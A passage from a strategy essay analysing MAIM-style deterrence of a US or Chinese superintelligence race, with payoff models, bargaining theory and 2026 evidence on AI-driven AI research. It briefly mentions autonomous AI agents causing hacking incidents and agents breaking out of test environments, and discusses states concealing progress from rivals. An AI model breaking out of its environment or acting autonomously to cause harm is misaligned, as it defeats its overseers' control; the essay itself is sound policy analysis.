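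Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. That gives the racing power a reason to speed up when threatened, particularly if it expects its rival to decide slowly.

The objection is strongest if restraint is worth nothing. But a state that gives up superintelligence may keep most of the benefits of ordinary AI, and its rival may agree to stop as well. If holding back is worth 40 units, an attack that is certain to happen deters even without punishment, because racing is then worth only 35. C is also unlikely to be zero when a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might refuse to risk such a large investment even when the expected gain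 favours it. These points do little to strengthen deterrence when the chance of attack is 0.1, because racing without punishment is then still worth 93.5.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival can direct its threats at the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that the racing power chooses safer ones. Suppose a slower method is worth 60 units and nobody would attack it. The racing power will prefer it to a recursion if the chance of an attack on the recursion exceeds 62%, even without punishment. This is a good answer to Rehman and colleagues, because denial that is too weak to stop a state from building AI can still change how the state builds it. But 62% is a high chance of attack to expect from a rival that doubts the danger. If the chance were 10%, the racing power would choose the recursion unless the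 punishment exceeded 335 units.

They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a strong response, but a racing power that believes its rival doubts decisive advantage does not expect one.

Some formal models of AI races focus on whether or when states pursue AGI, before anyone considers sabotage. In one from RAND, each state weighs the benefits of moving first against the risks of accelerating. The result could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race even though both would be better off if they both held back. A government that sees little advantage in moving first is less tempted to race, but its restraint does not stop an ambitious rival.

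*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares deploying AGI with launching a nuclear first strike. In its nuclear case, an attacker needs a prize larger than the sum of the fixed loss from attacking and the expected damage from retaliation, divided by the chance of disarming the enemy. With a fixed loss of 10, possible damage of 1,000 and a 0.5 chance of success, the prize must exceed 1,020. If the chance of success is 0.1, it must exceed 9,100. The threshold also rises with the possible damage, so the prospect of a worse war makes attacking less attractive. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, so even the prospect of a terrible one does not discourage a state from deploying.

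Sabotage could restore the missing penalty, since a state that holds back can avoid it. In this section's model, if the punishment is 50 and an attack is certain, the project must be worth more than 130 units for racing to be the better choice. If the chance of attack is 0.1, a project worth 7 units is enough.

### When one government misjudges the other

The racing power responds to what it thinks its rival believes. Suppose the punishment is 50 units, the rival's 20-unit cost includes inflicting it, and the racing power is sure of its own judgement. Four outcomes are possible:

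| Rival's actual view | What the racing power thinks | Result | Value to the racing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed (q = 0.8) | Rival is alarmed | It holds back and nobody attacks | 0 |
| Alarmed (q = 0.8) | Rival is doubtful | It goes ahead and the rival attacks | −15 on average |
| Doubtful (q = 0.1) | Rival is alarmed | It holds back although nobody would have attacked | 0 |
| Doubtful (q = 0.1) | Rival is doubtful | It goes ahead undisturbed | 100 |

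Whether the racing power holds back depends only on what it believes. Mistaking an alarmed rival for a doubtful one is the more dangerous error, because it leads to a result that neither government wanted. The racing power would have done better to hold back, and the alarmed government, by its own estimate, ends up 60.5 units worse off than if the project had never started, because the attack itself sets it back and half of the original danger remains.

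With a punishment of 50, the racing power holds back only if it is at least 87% confident that the other side is alarmed. Real governments would find it hard to be that confident, because espionage and routine preparation reveal so little about a rival's resolve.

A doubting power also has a reason to bluff. If it can frighten the racing power into stopping, it avoids a loss of 14.5 units without an attack. The racing power knows this, so it may dismiss a sincere warning as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, and that the United States might wrongly discount a real one.

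An alarmed government can prove its sincerity by accepting a loss that a doubter would not. The doubter would give up at most 14.5 units to stop the project, while the believer would give up as many as 81. A doubter would also be willing to make a speech, which sacrifices almost nothing, or launch a small cyberattack at a loss of 5 units, so the racing power would learn very little from either. It would learn more from a step that sacrificed 20 or 30 units, such as the government stopping its own most advanced AI programme or accepting a serious risk of retaliation. The racing power can't use the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder to distinguish a frightened rival from one that merely wants to slow a competitor.

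In the simple case above, if both governments know that the rival is alarmed, the racing power holds back, because it gets zero by doing so and −15 by going ahead, and the rival would rather attack than let the project continue. If both know that the rival is doubtful, the project can go ahead with nobody attacking. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither government can gain by changing its own choice alone. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM cannot settle into a Nash equilibrium, which is too strong for this simple case. Its warning about miscalculation does fit the cases in which the racing power misjudges its rival.

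### Why bargaining might fail

War and sabotage destroy things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. His two main explanations were that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, and that they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but thought these less important.

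The doubting power's temptation to bluff is a private-information problem. A commitment problem arises when the racing power promises not to abuse its future strength. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any successor without the same safeguard, though he doubts that it would bind itself so firmly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers similar instructions and hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. An alarmed rival has reason to distrust these restrictions, because a state with a decisive advantage could remove them and nobody could punish it.

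Doubt makes this problem easier to solve. A government that does not expect the racing power to become invincible expects to be able to enforce a promise later, and it would also ask for less. The believer would want compensation for an expected loss of 81 units, preferably in advance, while the doubter at 0.1 would accept about 15 and might agree to receive it over many years. The racing power could then win the doubter's consent by offering access to its models or a share of the profits, which would keep the peace without slowing the project.

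The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why large, rapid shifts in power are dangerous. Suppose two governments are dividing influence worth 100 units (the numbers here are not Powell's). If they fight, each receives on average a share equal to its strength, minus half of the 15 units the war destroys. The declining government has a strength of 60 today and will have 20 tomorrow. If it fights now, it can expect 60 − 7.5, or 52.5. If it waits, its rival could fight tomorrow for 80 − 7.5, or 72.5, and will not accept less, which leaves the declining government at most 27.5. It fights now because the shift of 40 is larger than the 15 units war would destroy.

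If the declining government's strength falls by only 5, the rival could get 37.5 by fighting tomorrow, which leaves up to 62.5 for the government. The government would get only 52.5 by fighting today, so it waits. The same is true for each of eight such shifts, and war is never the better choice even though the government's strength falls from 60 to 20.

This result assumes that both governments know how strong they are and how far the balance will move each time. It also assumes that the declining government proposes the terms, and that its rival accepts anything at least as good as fighting. Finally, it assumes that they renegotiate after every shift, and that there is enough to share between shifts to make each bargain worthwhile. But with the single large shift, nothing the declining government receives beforehand makes up for what it will lose.

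The time between shifts matters because a takeoff that looks smooth to engineers can still be too fast for diplomacy. If all eight shifts happen before the two sides have gained much from peace, the rival has little reason to accept 37.5 when it can soon demand 72.5. A declining government that expects this in effect faces a single shift of 40 and may attack at once. Eight small shifts could pass peacefully over eight years but might not over eight months.

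The declining government also has to anticipate the shift. If a doubting power expects a shift of 5 and the true shift is 40, it will wait even though Powell's reasoning gives it grounds for war. If it expects 40 and the true shift is 5, it may attack needlessly.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a shift in power as the result of a government's decision to invest in something that would make it stronger. A rival decides whether to attack before the investment pays off. If the rival can see the investment clearly and the shift would be large compared with the cost of war, the threat of attack is credible and the government does not invest. If the shift would be small, the threat is not credible and the government invests peacefully. War becomes possible when the shift would be large but the rival cannot tell whether the government has invested, and the rival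 may then attack a government that has not.

This is close to MAIM, and it separates the problem of seeing what the racing power is doing from the problem of making a threat credible. Inspections and better intelligence can help an alarmed rival with the first problem. They do not make a doubting rival's threat credible, because its willingness to attack depends on how large it thinks the shift in power will be. Even if Beijing knew exactly how many chips were in an American datacentre, it could still conclude that the result was not worth a war.

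Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), model two sides that begin with different prior beliefs. In many bargaining models, governments disagree only because each knows something the other does not, so they would agree if they shared what they knew. In Smith and Stam's model, governments can know the same facts and each other's opinions and still disagree. They fight a series of battles, learn from each result, and settle once their beliefs are close enough.

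Differing expectations lead to war when both sides are confident of winning, but in an AI race they could prevent conflict. If the racing power expects its project to transform the balance of power while its rival expects a useful but ordinary technology, both governments are content for the work to continue. They come into conflict only if the doubting power changes its mind while it can still act.

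## Whether a doubting power would be convinced in time

A doubting power might change its mind after a frightening demonstration, a leak from a foreign laboratory, or a sudden speed-up in its own AI programme. The threat of sabotage can deter the rival only if this happens while the rival's project is still vulnerable.

### What a rival can see from outside

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to watch each other's computing power, chips and datacentres, and the work of their AI scientists. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that hardware may be a poor guide to how close a project is to superintelligence, because better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. Satellite photographs of a datacentre would not show these advances.

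Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that caused a shock in January 2025. Its developer, DeepSeek, spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on frontier models and used much less infrastructure, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers, although by Arnold's account the United States had probably been watching Chinese AI closely since 2015.

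DeepSeek-R1 is an awkward example to use to alarm a sceptic. It shows that a country can make progress its rivals don't see coming, but also that a follower can catch up cheaply. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude from it that no American lead will last.

Arnold also thinks progress may come in spurts, so a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before foreign intelligence services understood what had happened. Those services have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, often at several sites, and there are others in Europe. Arnold expects China to have the easier task because security at Western laboratories is so lax. American agencies can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but they would probably find it harder to infiltrate the companies. China would therefore be better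 placed than the United States to discover that its doubts were mistaken.

A spy who can measure a project's progress can often steal its results too, so the racing power has reason to keep out all spies, even those who only want to check for danger. It might also spread false information to make its progress look slower, which Arnold considers a rational way to avoid sabotage. This deception would work especially well on a doubting power because it would confirm what that power already believed.

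Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes conflict more likely in any race to build advanced AI, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's proposals for transparency would help. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it gives less support to the prediction that rivals will intervene, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to push for better visibility.

### False alarms and missed warnings

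Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead, and respond with sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture, and China would reach superintelligence undisturbed.

He thinks a fearful government would worry more about missing a real threat, since it might never recover from that mistake. It might attack on weak evidence, and if each side expects the other to reason this way, both have a motive to strike first. A doubting power is more likely to err in the opposite direction. In the threshold model, it loses 100 units if its rival gains a decisive advantage, 5 if the rival gains a bearable lead, and 20 if it carries out sabotage. If sabotage works half the time, attacking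 on a false alarm leaves the power 17.5 units worse off on average, while failing to attack when the danger is real leaves it 30 units worse off. Despite the larger loss from missing a real danger, a government that thinks a false alarm is nine times as likely will still hold back.

New evidence can change those odds. Suppose a sign appears 80% of the time when a decisive advantage is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't. A government that starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a decisive advantage should move to about 23% after seeing one such sign, 44% after two and 68% after three, provided the signs are independent.

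A sceptical government may dispute how strong the evidence from each sign is. If it thinks ordinary, gradual progress would produce the same sign 60% of the time, seeing three such signs raises its confidence only to 21%. Two intelligence services could therefore read identical reports, reason correctly and still reach very different estimates, because they disagree about what gradual progress looks like.

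### Crossing a red line by degrees

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish an intelligence recursion, their proposed red line, from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. The distinction is clear in theory, but both kinds of research use the same chips, electricity and code. They differ in how much people still decide, which may change a little with each new model.

In MIRI's analysis, Abecassis describes the problem of "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards the forbidden outcome in steps too small to justify a response. He says the problem is familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan. He expects the help that AI gives to AI researchers to grow smoothly. A rival also can't watch for a model specialised for AI research, because any model that is very good at programming will probably be useful for that work.

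Even the developers struggle to judge how capable a model is. Abecassis notes that they have not been able to predict how good their next system will be at finding software vulnerabilities. They can also make a model much more capable after its main training, through further training or software that lets it act as an agent. A foreign government has to judge a model's capability from a distance, partly by interpreting the opinions of developers it spies on.

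He adds that a red line at full autonomy comes very late, because there is only a short "breakout" distance between an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive one, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. A government that waited for proof of full autonomy would have almost no margin for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise red lines. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States answered with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Courts also enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, but they think governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continued talks. If the talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show that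 a line had been crossed.

The comparison with cyberattacks fits a convinced government better than a doubting one. When a power grid fails, everyone can see the damage. The American government has also decided that such damage would be intolerable and has left only the exact threshold vague. A doubting power has not decided that a recursion would be intolerable, so talks would have to address whether a threshold is needed before discussing where to set it.

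The politicians who would have to order an attack can also miss gradual progress. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that AI advanced enormously during 2025 while becoming less visible to most people. Ordinary chatbot users hardly noticed the improvements because older models already answered their questions well. The largest gains were in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers used. An official who asked a chatbot the same simple questions every few months could easily have concluded that progress had stalled.

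Accidents are easier to notice. Autonomous AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, after which Amodei called on frontier laboratories to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Since these incidents did not produce agreement inside the United States, similar ones might not persuade a sceptical government abroad. They also tell us more about whether people can control AI than about whether a lead in it would be decisive.

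### How long a recursion would last

Abecassis mentions that some people find it plausible that a recursion would be over before a rival could identify it and respond. He gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja describe his worry as a recursion lasting days to weeks. They themselves cite projections of months to years. Arnold takes the possibility of a fast recursion seriously and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days.

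Whether months would be enough depends on how quickly the rival's government works. Suppose it needs six weeks to detect a recursion, four to agree that it is dangerous and two to launch an attack. The attack would come far too late to stop a recursion that lasted three weeks. If the recursion lasted six months, the government would have about three months left after the attack to assess the damage and try again, which it might need to do if sabotage only causes delays.

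A doubting power would spend much longer on the second step. If its leaders took five months to agree instead of four weeks, they would miss the six-month recursion as well. They could shorten the delay by deciding their response beforehand, but governments rarely authorize an attack on another great power over a danger they consider improbable.

A slower recursion may look more like the gradual progress these leaders already expect. If it lasted two years, the first six months might look like an unusually good period for one company. A faster recursion would be more striking but would leave less time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja's range of months to years therefore answers Abecassis if the government is already alarmed and looking for a recursion, but it is less reassuring if the government has yet to be persuaded. Transparency could allow earlier red lines, which would leave more time.

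### What outsiders could read in 2026

Public tests of AI models show what the models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that these tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. A rival government therefore has to rely on what companies choose to publish or what its spies can steal.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 the model "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up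 from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these estimates on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

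The index measures who does the work but not how fast it goes. As of September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a newer estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to its findings, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

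METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Staff told METR that this help came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions.

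Other signs came from the companies' staffing, goals and sales. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

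A believer and a doubter could each find support in these figures:

| Sign | Who measured it | A believer's reading | A doubter's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic | Claude led almost none of it six months earlier and may soon lead most of it | People still supervise all of it, and the company graded itself |
| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | METR, using Anthropic's data | AI has begun to accelerate its own development | Better tools make researchers more productive, as they have before |
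| AI agents work six hours for each employee hour | Anthropic | People already do a small part of the work | Hours of machine time say little about results |
| OpenAI has a "research intern" | OpenAI | A fully automated researcher is the next step | An intern needs somebody to set the task and check the result |
| AI companies' revenue grows 8-fold a year | Todd | More revenue pays for more chips, which speeds progress | AI is a very successful commercial product |

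A doubter could find more support in METR's report. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR warns that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade and might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

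Wilmers and colleagues also report that human attention has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A believer in decisive advantage would answer that the bottleneck may not last, because employees are already building tools to monitor the agents for them.

thezvi gives a believer's interpretation of the same report. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in the way. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Both men are extrapolating from a short period of rapid change. METR did say that it saw no significant bottleneck for the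 next 12 months, but it had revised its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in it.

The acceleration was much harder to see from outside the company. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including internal models undermines that argument. The Indian Express lists three models the public had not seen, all of which finished training between July and October 2026. A foreign intelligence service that carefully tested every released model could have missed most of the change.

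METR had far better access to Anthropic than any foreign government is likely to get lawfully, and it still disagreed with the company about whether its models had passed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

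In May, METR (2026) had also argued that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research at an earlier stage of automation. MAIM's red line has the same weakness. A project could speed up greatly with AI assistance without reaching full autonomy, and a rival watching only for autonomy would see no violation.

Publishing more evidence would help convince sceptics, but it might also help them catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted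 that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and risk giving others a roadmap. The missing evidence might not have settled the matter anyway, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The episode shows that informed people can change their minds quickly. thezvi says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The report led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. A government's experts might respond the same way, but they would then have to persuade generals and politicians who had paid much less attention.

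A reader who accepts every number may still doubt that a lead would be decisive. If China is six months behind and the American leader doubles its pace while China keeps to its old one, the gap after a year will equal 18 months of research at the old pace. That should worry an official who had counted on keeping up. The gap would matter less if China could speed up too, with its own AI assistants or stolen models. It would also matter less to an official whose confidence rested on nuclear weapons, since METR's measurements don't bear on whether those weapons would still deter. *Against racing to AGI* observes that losing the race is much less frightening if AI provides no decisive advantage, because the winner could not dominate the other countries combined and they might eventually catch up.

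### When belief rises and the opportunity shrinks

A doubting power could respond sensibly to all this evidence and still be too late. Suppose the project develops over four periods, and the doubting power's possible losses are the same as before. The probability it assigns to a decisive advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.7, about as fast as it would if fairly strong evidence appeared after each of the first three periods. Meanwhile, the racing power improves its security and keeps copies of its work in more places, so the chance that sabotage succeeds falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

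| Period | Belief in decisive advantage | Chance that sabotage works | Belief needed to attack | Expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −11.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −8.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | −5.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.00 | −5.7 |

The doubting power never attacks. By the third period, it thinks a decisive advantage is likely enough that it would have attacked in the second, when the threshold was 0.37, but the threshold has since risen to 0.55. By the fourth period, it thinks a decisive advantage is more likely than not, but sabotage has become so unreliable that even if the power were certain of a decisive advantage, an attack would only break even.

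A small change in timing reverses the result. If the chance of success had stayed at 0.5, the government would have attacked in the third period, with an expected gain of 1.5 units. It would also have attacked if its belief had risen one period sooner, because that belief would have reached 0.4 while the chance of success was still 0.5. Better intelligence and a more vulnerable project can therefore partly substitute for each other.

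Even a doubting power that knows from the start that sabotage will get harder prefers doing nothing to attacking in the first period, because it estimates that the attack would lose 11.3 units. It also can't act early on a conviction it expects to have later. If it were sure the evidence would eventually convince it, it would have good reason to be convinced already.

If an attack carried a loss of 5 units instead of 20 and worked just as often, the thresholds would be 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.21, and the doubting power would attack in every period. The example therefore applies only to sabotage serious enough to risk retaliation. If the racing power can predict how slowly its rival will be persuaded, it has no reason to fear such an attack in any of the four periods and has a strong incentive to improve its security as early as it can.

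### What hardening leaves

If the racing power blocks cyberattacks and removes disloyal staff, its rival may seem to have no way to stop the project except missile strikes. A government that had hoped to start with milder sabotage would then have to choose between accepting the project and attacking another great power's territory.

This is partly right, since datacentres would remain exposed to bombs and drones even after their networks were secure. Abecassis also thinks cyberattacks that destroy hardware would struggle even against AI projects without unusual security. The chips may have different makers and operators, and the operators could stop an attack from spreading simply by switching off the power. He doubts that drones or hypersonic missiles would reach enough of the hardware either, and because such attacks are overt, they severely test the attacker's resolve.

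The racing power would still depend on things outside its secure buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A blockade of chips or manufacturing equipment would do little to a datacentre that was already full, but it could slow the expansion a long project would need. The claim that military strikes would be the only option left is therefore too strong for a gradual takeoff, though it may hold for a recursion that needs no new hardware and finishes within months.

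Whether a doubting power acts depends partly on which means of sabotage it has. By the fourth period, its belief has reached 0.7. If it can disrupt the supply of chips at a loss of 10 units to itself, with the same one-in-five chance of stopping the project, the threshold for acting is 0.47, so it acts. If it has only military strikes, which might work 80% of the time but would lose it 60 units because of the risk of war, the threshold is 0.74, so it holds back. A power with a belief of 0.8 would order the strikes. Hardening can therefore restrain a government that is still somewhat doubtful while pushing an alarmed one towards a much more violent attack.

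Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the cost of hardening to slow the project. If the racing power hardened it while refusing to negotiate, they think other states could justifiably consider what they call "sober next steps".

Hardening would slow the project in this way only if the racing power took the threat seriously or had other reasons to improve its security. It usually has other reasons, since a company worried about criminals, industrial spies or its own AI agents breaking out of a test environment would adopt many of the same protections as one preparing for sabotage by a foreign state. A doubting power would probably interpret the hardening as ordinary protection of a valuable product, especially if its own laboratories were doing the same. It would find an open refusal of inspections harder to explain away, but it would demand inspections only if it were already worried.

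## What China and the United States say and do

A government planning a superintelligence project has to guess how its rivals see that project, mostly from public evidence such as speeches, economic plans, trade rules and the conduct of diplomats. Chinese and American leaders often spoke about AI in 2026, mostly about accidents, criminal misuse and commercial rivalry. They said much less about whether AI could leave one country unable to resist another.

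### "Super intelligence" as a name for AI

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on what the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for artificial intelligence in general, so the dialogue's name is not evidence that both presidents expect superintelligence. After the talks he wrote that the old name was inaccurate and that Xi seemed to like the new one. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, but China still uses "artificial intelligence" in its own statements.

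American officials can therefore talk often about superintelligence without meaning it in the strict sense. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that new risks will need managing "as SI advances", he could mean next year's coding agents. A foreign analyst who took the term literally would overestimate how much American officials expect from AI.

### Chinese leaders, ministries and laboratories

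Xi has raised the danger of losing control of AI several times. He warned of it explicitly in June, and in July he said countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He made the same point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the official Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi evidently expects AI to become powerful enough to do serious damage, but "loss of control" could mean anything from an agent that shuts down a hospital to a system that overpowers a government. His remarks also don't address what would happen if the United States built such a system and kept it under control.

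Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, has come closer to describing a foreign threat. In an essay in September he warned that AI in hostile hands could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security and its critical information infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). MAIM depends on officials like Chen who link foreign AI to the survival of the political system. But propaganda and hacking already pose the dangers he lists, and his remedy was modest. His ministry called for a faster start on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

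The same month, Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

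This reaction is weak evidence of doubt. A government that expected to lose a decisive race should welcome an offer by the leader to slow down, but Amodei wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on chip sales so that democracies would stay as far ahead as possible while they slowed. Beijing could have been very worried about American AI and still refused to endorse a plan for keeping China behind. Its refusal doesn't show how it would respond to a pause that bound both countries equally.

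China's economic plans focus mainly on spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan endorse the same programme and call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. These are the goals of a government that expects to gain from AI over many years. They are weaker evidence of what its generals believe, because a government is unlikely to publish a military forecast in an economic plan. Wide adoption would also bring Chinese laboratories money and data that they could use to build more advanced systems.

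Some of those laboratories have more ambitious goals than the plans do. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence would be only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Executives have commercial reasons to say this, but Chinese officials can now hear the case for superintelligence from Chinese companies as well as from Americans.

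Chinese scientists disagree about advanced AI. Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that the hidden danger of human extinction is "growing by the day". William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University found in 2025 that many prominent Chinese researchers doubt that large language models alone will lead to general AI, and that some are pursuing other designs with state support. This fits Delaney's impression that scepticism about these models is more common among influential people in China. Such a researcher may expect superintelligence eventually but see no reason to fear the models that American companies are training now.

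The Chinese government talks publicly about accidents, and its statements show that it wants to catch up and resents American restrictions, though they don't show whose advice reaches Xi. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, Beijing has one of the main reasons for calm that Wildeford and Delaney describe, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

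### What American officials expect from winning

Trump's slogan in September was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Taken literally, it expresses a belief in decisive advantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson said hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones. Leia Wang's explanation is that American leaders consider AI risky but worry most about technological competition when they think about China.

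The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a more modest kind of victory, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards and gains broad economic and military benefits. On this view, the United States wins if the world runs on American chips and models. A country that lost this contest would be poorer and weaker, but it could still defend itself.

In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that people had been wrong to predict a fast takeoff, in which one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. He observed that the leading models performed about equally well. He wrote this before the acceleration that METR measured in 2026, so his view may have changed. Still, if the White House's own adviser saw no takeoff in the leading American models in 2025, a reasonably well-informed Chinese official could have reached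 the same conclusion.

Trump sounds fairly relaxed about the technology. In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent has said that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, described American aims in more traditional terms, saying that the United States wants a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific and is not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

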